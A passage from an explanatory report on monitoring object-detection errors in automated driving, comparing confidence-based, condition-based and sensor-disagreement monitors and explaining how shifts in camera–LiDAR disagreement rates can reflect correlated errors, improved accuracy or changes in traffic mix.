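Confidence did worse than chance. Yatbaz and colleagues suggest that this is because frames with misses usually contain more objects, so at least one is likely to have a high score. This is a hard test for confidence because a missed object has no score, and the result is little evidence of whether confidence can reveal a wrong label. The averaged score doesn't test consistency over time either, since it ignores whether objects change class or disappear.

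TRIM's advantage is modest. When it catches 80% of the frames with a miss, it also flags 50% of the others, so only about 22% of its alarms are correct, compared with 15% if it flagged frames at random. Yatbaz and colleagues present it as one signal among several, not as a safety mechanism in itself. TRIM also needs labelled training data and access to the detector's internals, which a supplier or coalition partner may refuse.

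Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, predict errors from the operating conditions instead. Their monitor learns readable rules that link weather, type of scene, time of day and image quality to the detector's past errors. It could warn that both the camera and the LiDAR are unreliable in fog, even when they agree. They report a larger gain in safety than other runtime monitors achieved on their dataset, without making the system unavailable too often. But such rules describe conditions, so they can't identify a single misclassified truck on a clear afternoon.

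Yatbaz and colleagues did not compare TRIM with a monitor that uses a second sensor. The closest comparison is in Gorbett and Jana's work on language models. On a multiple-choice exam, a second model's reaction predicted errors better than the first model's own uncertainty, but on a general-knowledge test it did worse for some pairs of models. It would be unwise to rely on that evidence to choose between these monitors at a junction.

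The operator can make the comparison with the sample of agreed objects. In the example with shared errors, 3,000 agreed objects contain about 64 silent errors. Suppose a confidence monitor flags 30 of them, along with 300 correct labels. It would catch almost half of the errors that the disagreement monitor misses, with ten false alarms for each one caught. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the same trade-off between missed errors and false alarms that determines the alarm threshold.

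### When the disagreement rate changes

A monitor can become less useful after installation without any visible fault. The disagreement rate is the easiest warning sign to track, but it is hard to interpret, especially when it falls.

Suppose the camera and LiDAR services used to disagree on 9.7% of objects and now disagree on 6%. With 10,000 objects, random variation in the rate is only about 0.3 percentage points if the objects are independent, so chance doesn't explain the drop. As calculated earlier, the drop could mean that both services have improved to an error rate of about 3.1%, or that the LiDAR service now repeats 40% of the camera service's errors, perhaps because both vendors have adopted the same base model.

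Both changes can also happen together. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models chose the same wrong answer more often if they came from the same developer, used the same base architecture or had similar sizes, and that more accurate models shared more errors. Sensor services may not follow the same pattern, but suppose both services cut their error rate from 5% to 4% while the LiDAR starts to repeat half of the camera's errors. Alarms would fall from 969 to 400 per 10,000 objects, while silent errors would rise from 6 to 200.

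A third source can help to show, without new labels, why the camera and LiDAR services disagree less than before. Suppose the radar service hasn't changed and errs independently on 5% of objects. If the camera service has improved to a 3.1% error rate, its disagreement with the radar will also fall, from 9.7% to about 7.9%. If the camera and LiDAR services have only become more alike, each will disagree with the radar as often as before. This test fails if the radar's supplier has switched to the same base model as the other two.

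Labelling a random sample of the objects the services agree on gives a more reliable answer, and the sample can be small. If the LiDAR repeats 40% of the camera's errors, about six objects in a sample of 300 would be misclassified. If both services have improved and still err independently, there would probably be none. The operator should label a new sample after every large change in the disagreement rate, and after any notice that a supplier has changed its base model or training data, even if the rate stays the same.

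The mix of traffic can also change the disagreement rate. If the services disagree on 5% of vehicles and 15% of cyclists, the overall rate is 6% when cyclists make up a tenth of traffic and 8% when they make up three tenths. More cyclists in a warm spring could look like a failing sensor, and fewer in winter could hide a service that is getting worse at recognizing them. Tracking the rate separately for each class, as labeled by one chosen source, makes it easier to tell changes in traffic from changes in performance. If the rate rises suddenly in every class at once, the operator should check the sensors' clocks and mounts before suspecting a classifier.
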